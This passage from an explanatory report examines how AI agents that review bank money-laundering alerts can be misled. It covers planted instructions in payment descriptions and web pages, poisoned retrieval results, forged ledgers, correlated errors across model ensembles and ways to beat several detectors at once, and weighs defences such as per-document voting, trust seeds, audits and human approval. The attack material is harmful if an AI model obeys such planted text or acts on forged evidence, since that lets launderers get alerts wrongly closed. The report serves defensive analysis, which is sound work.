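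A forger would then have to break into the issuer's systems or get a false record into them. Northstar could have reported its invented sales to the tax authorities, but it would have had to pay tax on any profit it declared. Some launderers accept that cost because it makes their money look legitimate. A matching tax record therefore wouldn't clear the company, but it would be much stronger evidence than a ledger that took an afternoon to write.

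The agent must also contact the real issuer. If a supplier's letter is forged, the forger probably controls any web address it gives for confirming that it is genuine. The bank should keep its own list of issuers' addresses and not let the agent take them from the evidence.

Going to the issuer can also protect innocent people. An agent that finds a web page accusing a customer of fraud can look for the case in court records. A missing case wouldn't disprove the accusation, because many frauds never reach court. But if the page describes a conviction that no court has recorded, the agent should give it much less weight.

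If the bank can't contact the issuer, a digital signature can show whether the customer's copy has been altered. The issuer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The bank's software recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Changing one digit of an invoice changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the public key to the issuer's name.

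Digital signatures help only if the software checks them properly. In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that 21 of 22 desktop PDF viewers could report a valid signature on a document altered after signing. Software makers fixed those flaws, but the PDF format allows additions to a signed file, which makes it easy to get the check wrong. The software also has to check who vouched for the signer's certificate, because anybody can create one in a bank's name.

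A language model should not do any of this checking. If it receives only a document's text, it can't tell a real signature from the typed words "digitally signed by". The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also favoured official-sounding names. Ordinary code should check the signature and pass the result to the agent separately. The larger problem is that most of a small importer's invoices and contracts probably have no digital signature.

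The best-known system for photographs and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which companies including Adobe and Microsoft founded in 2021. Its content credentials are signed records attached to a file, showing which device or software made the file and any edits since. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some cameras from Leica, Sony and Nikon can add them. Image generators from OpenAI and Adobe add credentials that identify their pictures as AI-generated.

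In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid credential on a picture the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates, which invalidated honest photographers' credentials along with any forged ones.

Credentials are also easy to lose. Screenshots don't preserve them, and many websites strip them from uploaded pictures. A forger can therefore remove the record showing that an AI system generated a picture of a full warehouse. Most genuine pictures have no credentials either, so investigators can infer little from their absence.

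A credential from a camera is more useful, but somebody can point the camera at a screen or photograph another company's warehouse. C2PA could help a bank a little with pictures of premises and damaged goods. It would help much less with a ledger, because the person who wrote it may have invented the sales, even if nobody has edited it since.

### Stolen and rented identities

Once a system ties evidence to an identity, criminals have more reason to steal someone else's identity. They can do this by taking over an email account, a bank account or a company's signing key. Their evidence then appears to come from the real owner until the owner notices the theft. Issuers can revoke a stolen key, but the bank has to check whether the key has been revoked when it reads the document, and again if it relies on the document later.

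Renting an identity is harder to stop, because the owner cooperates. A student might lend a bank account to a launderer, or a pensioner might become the director of a company they know nothing about. Their passports are genuine and their faces match the photos, so they pass the same checks as anyone else. Better passport checks could increase demand for such people by making invented identities useless.

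Provenance still gives the bank useful evidence. PKF Francis Clark tells people with several roles at Companies House to link each one to their verified identity. If a pensioner directs forty companies, those links make the companies much easier to connect than if each had an invented director. The launderer can hire forty pensioners instead, but has to find, pay and trust each one, and any of them might talk to the police.

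The bank should not assume that the person it finds is the criminal, or even knows about the crime. Some money mules believe they have taken an ordinary job. An agent that stops investigating once it has verified a name could report the mule and close the case without pursuing the launderer.

### Honest people without verifiable records

A strict provenance policy can mostly harm innocent people. In the example of 1,000 alerts, suppose the bank replaces the web profile with a record that nobody can buy, again available to 60% of innocent customers and 10% of guilty ones. Then 360 innocent customers and 90 guilty ones lack the record. Customers without it are twice as likely to be guilty as alerted customers overall (20% rather than 10%), but four out of five of them are innocent.

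Sending all 450 to a human investigator might be reasonable if the bank has enough staff, but closing their accounts would not be. People who have recently moved to a country, traders who deal mostly in cash, and businesses whose suppliers keep paper records may have good explanations that they can't prove digitally.

Email checks also reject some honest messages, though on a smaller scale. The industry group MAAWG explains that SPF can fail when a forwarding service passes on a legitimate message, because the service's server isn't on the original sender's list. DKIM often survives forwarding, so a receiving server that accepts messages passing either check rejects fewer honest ones. A bank could likewise accept any of several kinds of evidence for the same fact.

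Under FATF's draft guidance, a payment message can give a year of birth when the full date isn't available, or a town and country in place of a full address, and banks should treat it as complete. They also don't have to reject every payment with missing information. Name checks should allow for missing accents, different name orders and spelling differences that come from converting a name from another alphabet. AFME (2026), which represents banks in European financial markets, asked FATF to treat mismatches as signs of risk rather than conclusive evidence of fraud or error.

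An agent's instructions need to make the same allowance, or the agent may treat a failed check as evidence against the customer. A man whose name is spelled differently in his bank records and on his passport could then look more suspicious than a money mule whose documents pass every check.

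## Combining several models and several sources

An ensemble combines several opinions or pieces of evidence into one decision. A bank can use one to reduce the risk that a single failed name check condemns an honest customer or that a single forged ledger clears a guilty one. It might have five models read the same case file and follow the majority, or check the same fact with a tax office, a court database and a newspaper archive. Using five models protects the bank when one of them misreads the file, but much less when the file itself is false, because all five read the same forgery.

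### Five votes and one poisoned page

Suppose five models each wrongly close 10% of the alerts they should escalate. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are wrong about the same alert is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. (There are 10 ways to choose three models out of five, and 5 ways to choose four.) The majority is wrong less than a tenth as often as a single model.

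Now suppose half of that 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a poisoned page that fools any model that reads it. All five models are then wrong together on 5% of the alerts. On the rest, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%, and the majority errs 0.13% of the time. Overall, the majority's error rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 = 0.051,

or about 5.1%. Voting removes nearly all of the independent errors and none of the shared ones, so even a hundred models would be wrong about 5% of the time.

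A shared cause may also make errors more likely without making them certain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a majority vote still has a minimum error rate in that case, however many models take part. As the number of models grows, the error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where e is each model's own error rate, ρ measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the errors go together, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If e is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the minimum is about 3.5%.

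### How alike the models' mistakes are

Language models share many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

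This also weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first one's work. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, the models gave credit for wrong answers that they would have chosen themselves. A model that reviews closed alerts may likewise approve a wrong closure if it would have made the same mistake.

Similar models can also hurt innocent people, because a customer whom one bank wrongly rejects may be rejected by other banks too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer interviewed the applicants ranked highest by a randomly assigned language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared error explains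 only part of the gap.

A majority vote can do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one. Weak models on the panel probably account for some of the shortfall, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

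Choosing among several models' answers can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). That was more than twice the rate he predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, so a bank that compares its models two at a time may underestimate how often all of them will fail on the same case. All 14 models in Bretton's anti-money laundering test failed the same 24 of 79 cases, so no method of choosing among their answers could have passed more than 70%.

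Running one model several times is even less useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that repeated estimates from one small model scatter at random around that model's usual answer. Averaging them removes the scatter but not any error in the usual answer.

Choosing models that work differently helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, on the theory that models that write similarly also fail similarly. Panels of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels chosen at random. They argue that the number of companies or model families on a panel is a poor guide to whether its members will fail together.

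All of these studies measured errors that nobody had deliberately caused. A launderer will look for evidence that fools every model, so a bank that measures the correlation between models' errors on untampered files will probably underestimate the correlation under attack.

Mixing models may work better against planted instructions than against false evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but 95 of the attacks that beat an open Qwen model failed against every closed model. A planted instruction often exploits a quirk of one model's training, which another model may not share. A good forgery would also fool a person, so it doesn't depend on such a quirk.

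### Three weak detectors

A bank might instead combine several detectors and reject anything that any of them flags. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea on image recognition, where an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that the software mislabels it. They combined three detectors designed by different research groups and treated a picture as suspicious if any detector flagged it.

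The attacker treated the three detectors as one. A program adjusted each picture until the software mislabelled it and even the most suspicious detector accepted it. This required 60% more distortion than fooling the software alone, but a person still couldn't see the changes. The researchers also found that attacks designed for one detector often beat the others. Those designed for a detector that examined the network's inner layers fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time.

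Their attacker knew exactly how every detector worked, which a launderer wouldn't. *ATHENA* (2020) also argues for combining many diverse weak defences, because two or three rarely cover every type of attack. That reply is reasonable, but only if the defences fail for different reasons. Three injection filters trained on the same public collection of attacks could all miss the same new wording.

### Answering from one document at a time

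When a model reads ten documents together, one poisoned document can change how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers.

The system asks the model the same question ten times, each time with a different document. It discards any answer of "I don't know" and extracts keywords from the rest. It counts each keyword only once per answer, so repeating a claim within a poisoned document doesn't raise the claim's count. The model then writes a final answer using only the keywords that appeared in enough answers, without seeing the documents again.

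This makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage. The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system takes a majority vote. Suppose the attacker controls at most k of the ten documents, and count only the votes from the others. If

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k,

then the attacker can't change the result, because k documents can add at most k votes to the runner-up. For example, if eight honest documents split six to two, two poisoned ones can only bring the runner-up up to four. This holds whatever the poisoned documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

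With one poisoned document in ten, the small model Mistral-7B was guaranteed to answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 81% without an attack. When it had to write short answers to similar questions, the guarantee covered only 38%. These guarantees describe the worst case, and the attacks Xiang and colleagues tried succeeded at most 15% of the time.

Reducing documents to keywords also loses detail. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a separate model instead checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. Ties go to documents that the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads those documents in full. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, with and without a planted instruction in the top-ranked one. The first two rows for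 each condition give the percentage of correct answers, and the biography rows give a score out of 100.

| Task | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, no attack | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| General questions, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Recent news, attacked | 49 | 68 | 70 |
| General questions, attacked | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
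| Biographies, attacked | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |

RobustRAG lost about 6 points on the questions and 20 on the biographies even when nobody attacked. That loss is serious for a bank because an investigator's report is more like a biography than a quiz answer. ReliabilityRAG avoided most of the loss.

Later designs have improved the results further. *PRA-RAG* (2026) reports 68% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate in one test where a fifth of the retrieved texts were poisoned. *RAGSentinel* (2026) represents each document as a point in space and looks for the region where most of the points lie. Both still rely on clean documents outnumbering poisoned ones.

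### When the honest documents are a minority

RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten documents are poisoned, and the main proof for ReliabilityRAG covers at most two in ten. Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that few documents are poisoned, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top search results. This is reasonable for a question about the world's highest mountain, but the owner of an obscure import company may have written most of the pages that mention the company.

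Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show that a defence can fail abruptly when poisoned text dominates. One detector looked for unusual patterns in how well passages matched the question. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, but none when all five were, presumably because the poisoned passages no longer stood out.

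Researchers disagree about whether search rankings can help identify reliable sources. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues are probably right about famous subjects, which have thousands of established pages competing for the top places, but Xiang and colleagues have the better argument for most of a bank's customers.

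These methods can fail on adverse media even without an attacker. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which proposes another defence, explicitly assumes that the clean passages agree on the right answer and that at least two support it. But only one local newspaper may have reported a customer's fraud conviction, while the other nine search results don't mention it. If the system counts those nine as votes for "no adverse information", it will clear the customer. It should count them as "I don't know", so the article wins by one vote to none. Even then, one planted page denying the conviction would produce a tie.

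Reading documents separately can also hide connections between them. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of RobustRAG with one poisoned passage among five. On questions that a single document can usually answer, it cut the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim from 42% to 20%. On questions requiring facts from several documents, it removed the claim from 15 of 100 answers and introduced it into 15 others, though some of those answers may have mentioned the claim only to reject it.

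Investigations often require connecting facts from different pages. One page might name Northstar's director, and another might report that the same man was convicted of fraud at a different company. Neither page alone links Northstar to a crime.

### One verdict from ten page scores

Systems like the Luxembourg screening agent score each page and then combine the scores. The formula they use determines which manipulations work. The table continues the earlier invented example, in which an adverse page scores 0.9 for negativity and a harmless one scores 0.05.

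| Customer's ten pages | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, four true adverse pages | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Guilty, three of the four removed | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Guilty, all four removed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Innocent, one planted accusation | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Innocent, six planted accusations | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Unlike the mean, the maximum is not diluted by other pages, because it stays at 0.9 as long as one adverse page remains. But this also lets an enemy incriminate an innocent person by planting a single page. Using the median removes the influence of any minority of pages, true or false. This protects an innocent customer from a single false accusation, but it also clears a fraudster when other pages outnumber four true articles against him.

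A bank could compromise by using the second- or third-highest score. If it uses the third-highest, someone trying to frame a customer has to plant three accusations instead of one, but a launderer can leave two true, incriminating articles in place and still get a low score. The more the rule protects innocent customers, the easier it becomes for guilty ones to avoid detection. No formula for combining scores can recover a page that the search never returned.

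The maximum score is still useful for deciding what to investigate. A score of 0.9 is a good reason to check who published the page and whether a court record supports it, but a weak basis for closing an account. After that check, the bank can count publishers rather than pages, so that twenty copies of one press release count once. Search engines had to solve a similar problem when people began creating fake links to raise their sites' rankings.

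### Links as votes

Early search engines such as Google treated a link from one page to another as a vote for the second page, and gave more weight to votes from important pages. The formula, PageRank, is

score of a page = 0.85 × (sum of the shares it receives from pages that link to it) + 0.15/N,

where N is the number of pages on the web. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to.

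The weakness is that every page gets a score of at least 0.15/N, even if nothing links to it. Spammers exploited this by building link farms, large groups of worthless pages that all link to the page they want to promote. If a farm has 1,000 pages with no incoming links, each has a score of 0.15/N and passes on 85% of it, so together they add 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15/N to the target's score. That is 850 times the score of a page with no incoming links, and the spammer can double it by making another 1,000 pages.

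*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a method that gives a starting score only to a small seed set of sites that a person has checked, rather than to every page. Trust then spreads from those sites through their links, weakening at each step. A link farm with no links from trusted sites has no score to pass on, so adding more pages to it gains nothing.

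They started with the 25,000 sites whose links led to the largest parts of the web and kept about 7,900 that appeared in major web directories. They then checked the top 1,250 by hand and accepted only 178 as seeds, each run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, a company or a government body.

Gyöngyi and colleagues then ranked 31 million sites with both PageRank and TrustRank and checked a sample for spam. Almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from PageRank's second-highest group, which held 665 sites, were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none. The test wasn't blind, because Gyöngyi both picked the seeds and judged the sample, but bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

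Once free votes were worthless, spammers needed links from real sites, and Gyöngyi and colleagues already knew of several ways to get them. Some spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards. Others built honey pots, which attracted links from honest people by offering something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, and contained hidden links to spam. So many spammers copied an entire web directory that spam was common among the sites that first looked like good seeds. Spammers later bought links from legitimate sites and took over abandoned domains that trusted sites still linked to.

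TrustRank made web spam harder, though it didn't end it, because spammers needed links from trusted sites as well as pages of their own. They could create a thousand pages for almost nothing, but a link from a university required someone there to make a mistake or take a bribe.

A bank could build its own seed set from courts, regulators and established newspapers, and give a page more weight if those sources cite it. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, the RAGRank system uses the authority of sources when choosing documents for a model. Eliminalia's fake newspapers would probably have gained little weight this way, because real newspapers had little reason to link to them.

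Small honest outlets could get low trust scores, however. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't separate the good ones from the bad. Wu, Goel and Davison add in *Topical TrustRank* that a seed set may cover some subjects poorly and that the method favours larger communities. A list of trusted national newspapers might give no weight to a local outlet like Página 66, even when no other outlet has investigated a company. A bank should therefore check a story with a low trust score rather than ignore it.

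### Reviews bought in bulk

Fake reviews are harder to discount than a link farm, because each one can come from a different real person. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied sellers who recruited reviewers for their Amazon products in large private Facebook groups. The sellers' average ratings rose briefly, and the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products.

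Reading reviews closely doesn't help much in spotting fake ones. Hollenbeck told Nautilus, in *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, that the people who write them have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter, so they write what looks like an authentic review. The links between accounts are a better clue, as FRAUDAR showed.

Separate people aren't necessarily separate sources of evidence for a bank. Fifty reviewers with real names count as one source if the same seller paid them all. So do twelve suppliers who each confirm a sale, if the launderer owns all twelve.

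The rise in one-star reviews also suggests that a seller has to keep paying to outweigh the reviews of real customers. A bank can therefore look at how a company's reputation has changed over several years. A company that received fifty glowing reviews in one month and bad ones ever since deserves more suspicion than its average rating suggests.

### What makes two sources independent

In the earlier example, a favourable web profile multiplied the odds of innocence by six, from 9:1 to 54:1. A second piece of evidence of equal strength would raise them to 324:1 if the two were independent. If it only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 54:1. An agent that multiplies anyway will estimate that 1 customer in 325 is guilty when the true figure is 1 in 55.

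The two pieces of evidence must be independent specifically among guilty customers. Errors in a ledger and a set of invoices might be unrelated at most honest companies, but at a launderer's company one person writes both, so if one is a convincing forgery, the other probably is too.

It helps to ask what single act could falsify both sources.

| Two sources that agree | What could falsify both |
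|---|---|
| Northstar's sales ledger and its invoices | One afternoon of writing |
| Articles on two news sites | One press release or one reputation firm |
| This year's forged contract and last year's note that the trade was documented | One forgery |
| Northstar's tax return and its customs declarations | Lying to two authorities, with tax and duty to pay |
| A tax return and a shipping company's own delivery records | A false return, plus real shipments or a bribed employee |

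The sources in the last row are usefully independent because corrupting one doesn't help the launderer corrupt the other. They don't prove innocence, since a launderer might ship real but worthless goods and declare invented profits. However, the launderer would have to pay for both.

A bank also has to consider how it obtains the evidence. The hyphen that hid adverse articles from Unit21's agent would probably have hidden them from a second search engine too, since many search engines treat hyphens the same way. A court database with separate boxes for first name and surname might have found the person, because it would have treated the hyphen as part of the name or rejected it with an error.

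## Raising the attacker's costs and auditing closed cases

Making forgeries expensive can protect a bank even when its agent can't recognise them. For example, a fraudster might have to ship real goods to support a false tax return. Reinvestigating some closed cases can also help, as long as the investigators don't rely on the evidence that misled the agent.

### The price of one wrongful closure

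An attacker's average spending on each success is

cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance that one attempt succeeds.

The transfer that carried the planted instruction at bunq cost €0.02. If 0.2% of such attempts led to a wrongful closure, each success would cost 0.02 / 0.002 = €10. If every attempt also cost the launderer an account worth €500, each success would cost about 500 / 0.002 = €250,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the account price is invented and the 0.2% is the success rate of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test, which didn't involve bank investigations.

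| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Cost per success at €0.02 an attempt | Cost per success at €500 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | €100 | €2,500,000 |
| 0.2% | €10 | €250,000 |
| 40% | €0.05 | €1,250 |

Making the agent harder to fool does little on its own if attempts are nearly free, since a tenfold improvement only raises the attacker's cost from €10 to €100. Taking away accounts works much better against planted instructions but does little against false evidence. False evidence may succeed about as often as the last row assumes, and a launderer might willingly pay €1,250 to get an alert closed.

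Even the €250,000 depends on the bank reacting to failed attempts. If the agent ignores a planted instruction without reporting it, the launderer keeps the account and can try again. If the launderer loses an account in only one attempt in ten, the cost of each success falls to €25,000. The bank also has to act against the right person, because the recipient of a two-cent transfer didn't write its description.

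### What it cost to sell pills by email

Spammers faced the same calculation. In 2008 researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. Over 26 days the computers under observation tried to send almost 350 million pharmacy emails. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, about one for every 12.4 million messages.

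The orders averaged close to $100. Hiring a spammer cost about $80 per million messages, so at 12.4 million messages per sale, each sale would have cost roughly $990. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, which would have made sending far cheaper. They estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

The researchers warned against applying their response rate to other campaigns, but it is consistent with spammers' thin profit margins, which made filters useful even when spammers could evade them.

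### Closing the sellers' bank accounts

In a later project, *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of a spammer's business that was most expensive to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam and bought goods from the sites behind them. The banks that issued their payment cards then helped them identify the banks that received the money.

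Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam that they studied. Spammers could buy a new web address for a dollar or so and rent another server almost at once, but opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks. Most banks also refused such risky customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank.

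Soon afterwards, companies began to use this weakness against the sellers. A software maker would buy a counterfeit copy of its own product, then complain to the card network, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act. Banks that did not act risked fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 groups of sellers through two years of test purchases and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

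The table shows what happened on the next test purchase after a seller stopped using an account.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly drove pharmacies to other banks and didn't make them any more likely to stop selling. Software sellers did much worse, although the last column covers only 16 accounts. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the software campaign's persistence in targeting every group of sellers and pursuing each new account. Even sellers who found another bank could lose the money their old bank had held back to cover refunds, often more than $1 million.

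Some sellers adapted by telephoning new customers or demanding photo identification to keep out investigators. This also drove away real buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two software groups kept their accounts by withdrawing the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands. Pharmacies disguised payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics, and the share of their payments carrying the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Some sellers tried Bitcoin, apparently without success.

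The effect on software sellers lasted at least seven or eight months, from the start of the campaign in November 2011 to the end of the study in mid-2012. Pharmacies were still in business, but under strain. In June 2012 a manager of one pharmacy programme explained on a Russian-language forum why such businesses struggled to keep reliable card processing, according to the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2012). Igor Gusev, who had helped to found another programme, had told the site that online pharmacies would be "dead within two years" if somebody could cut off their card payments. He probably overestimated the effect, given how many pharmacies changed banks.

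Card networks still use this approach. Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a vendor's guide, says Mastercard now gives a merchant's bank 72 hours to investigate a suspected scam.

### Steps a launderer can't avoid

Launderers also need things they can't forge. Northstar can fake any number of invoices, but the money has to leave the account before anybody can spend it. A bank could hold large transfers from new accounts for a day, or limit how much of a large cash deposit can leave at once. Neither measure requires the bank to decide whether the sales ledger is genuine, and both keep the launderer's money longer in an account the bank may freeze.

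But the comparison with spam fails in important ways. Sellers of pills and software depended on two card networks that could punish any member bank, while a launderer can use banks in many countries, cryptocurrency exchanges, cash couriers or shipments of overpriced goods. Investigators could also find a seller's bank by buying something for a few tens of dollars. Launderers don't advertise to the public, so identifying one of their accounts takes much more work.

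Customers put off by a pharmacy's identity checks could cancel their orders. Launderers have more reason to tolerate delays, because they already have the criminal money and need to launder it. An honest importer with an urgent bill may suffer more from a one-day hold than a patient launderer does.

Disruption can also be brief if demand remains. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), a study of services that knock websites offline for a fee, found that reporting their PayPal accounts could limit their ability to accept payments. But *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that when police later seized many such services' websites, attack volume recovered in about six weeks. A bank that closes one laundering network's accounts should expect somebody to look for replacements.

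### How many closed alerts to check

The bank also has to find the cases that got through. Suppose it checks n closed alerts at random, and a share r of all its closures are wrongful. If reviewers recognise every wrongful closure they see, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The same formula describes an attacker's repeated attempts, but it fits the bank's checks better because random selection makes them almost independent. If r is 0.1%, checking 3,000 alerts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful closure.

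If reviewers recognise only 30% of the wrongful closures they see, the rate they can detect falls to 0.03%, and the bank needs about 10,000 checks for the same chance. At an hour each, those checks would occupy roughly six people for a year.

An assumption as low as 30% may be reasonable, since the launderer designed the evidence to convince an investigator. People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. To counter this, airport security systems add images of weapons to scans of real bags. A bank could add test cases with known forgeries to the audit, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many forgeries they miss.

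A random audit is better at revealing that a problem exists than at finding every case. If a bank closes 100,000 alerts a year and 100 of those closures are wrongful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them. The forged-ledger network, with 12 wrongful closures, would have a 69% chance of having none of them sampled. If reviewers recognised only 30% of the wrongful closures they saw, the network would have about a 90% chance of escaping detection.

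The bank can improve those odds by dividing its alerts into groups and sampling the small or risky groups more heavily. Checking all 20 of the year's alerts about home goods wholesalers with large cash deposits would take little time, and a reviewer who saw the network's 12 similar ledgers together might become suspicious even if each looked convincing alone. Cases that an agent closed because of a document from the customer also deserve extra checks.

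Within each group, the selection must still be random. If a bank checks only large transactions, launderers who notice the pattern can keep theirs small. If it checks only cases the agent rated as uncertain, it will miss those in which false evidence led the agent to a confident but wrong conclusion. The bank should draw the sample with ordinary software after the agent has closed the alerts, so that nothing in a case file can influence the choice.

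Reviewers also need fresh evidence, because the ledger that misled the agent may mislead them too. They might check a document with its issuer, or ask another bank about a shared counterparty where the law allows. After a few months, they can also check whether the customer's later payments fitted the original explanation, though by then the money may be gone.

Each wrongful closure that reviewers find gives the bank a corrected label for future training and a reason to search for related cases. Finding none is weaker evidence, because reviewers may miss some. If they check 3,000 closures and find none wrongful, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of its closures are wrongful, but only if reviewers recognise every wrongful closure they check. If they recognise 30%, the true rate could be more than 0.3%.

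### Asking a person to approve

Banks could instead have a person approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Mick McNeil, who runs a company that sells controls for AI agents, admits that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). He says that in his company's deployments, agents recommend and people approve anything significant.

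Experiments cast doubt on how much this protects against a persuasive but wrong recommendation. In a study published in 2023, researchers in Cologne asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

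An older experiment resembles first-line alert review more closely. In 1999, American researchers gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to mention a problem, these participants were more likely to miss it than those who had no aid. An investigator who reads "no adverse media found" may likewise be less inclined to search than one who starts with no findings.

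Neither experiment tested bank investigators, whose training might make them more suspicious. But the radiologists had genuine images to examine, whereas a bank employee with a forged ledger could ignore the agent and still make the same mistake.

Human approval is therefore most useful when the agent has misread good evidence or obeyed a planted instruction. The bank can make approval more reliable by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, and by mixing closed cases with escalated ones so that reviewers can't guess what the agent decided. This takes longer, so a bank may get more protection from reviewing a few cases thoroughly than from quickly approving every case.

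### Secrecy and delayed feedback

Attackers learn less from their experiments when they can't see the rules or, as Lowd and Meek's spam tests showed, the results. A bank can keep its agent's instructions and thresholds private, and it can wait before restricting an account over one suspicious document, since an immediate restriction would show the launderer which document failed.

Suppose a launderer tries 200 cover stories in 200 accounts. If the bank restricts each failed account the next morning, the launderer soon knows which stories to keep. If the bank waits and restricts several groups of accounts together, the launderer learns much less. But the launderer can keep moving criminal money through the accounts during the delay, and fraud victims may lose their chance of recovering their money. The bank must also still file any suspicious activity report (SAR) on time.

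A bank should assume that launderers will eventually learn its fixed rules, since employees change jobs, vendors sell similar systems to several banks, and launderers can compare notes. Random audits are less vulnerable to this, because a launderer who knows that the bank will check 3% of closed alerts still can't know which ones.

Secrecy also harms customers who have done nothing wrong. A shopkeeper who loses an account because of a planted accusation can't rebut it without knowing what it was. According to *FCA AI strategy*, a guide for credit brokers, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires safeguards for fully automated decisions, including rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. A bank can explain a disputed fact without revealing its thresholds, for example by telling the shopkeeper that a web page reports a fraud conviction. The ban on tipping off can prohibit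 even that once a SAR is involved. In those cases, someone independent of the original decision should review the full file and check the accusation against fresh evidence.

### What supervisors ask for

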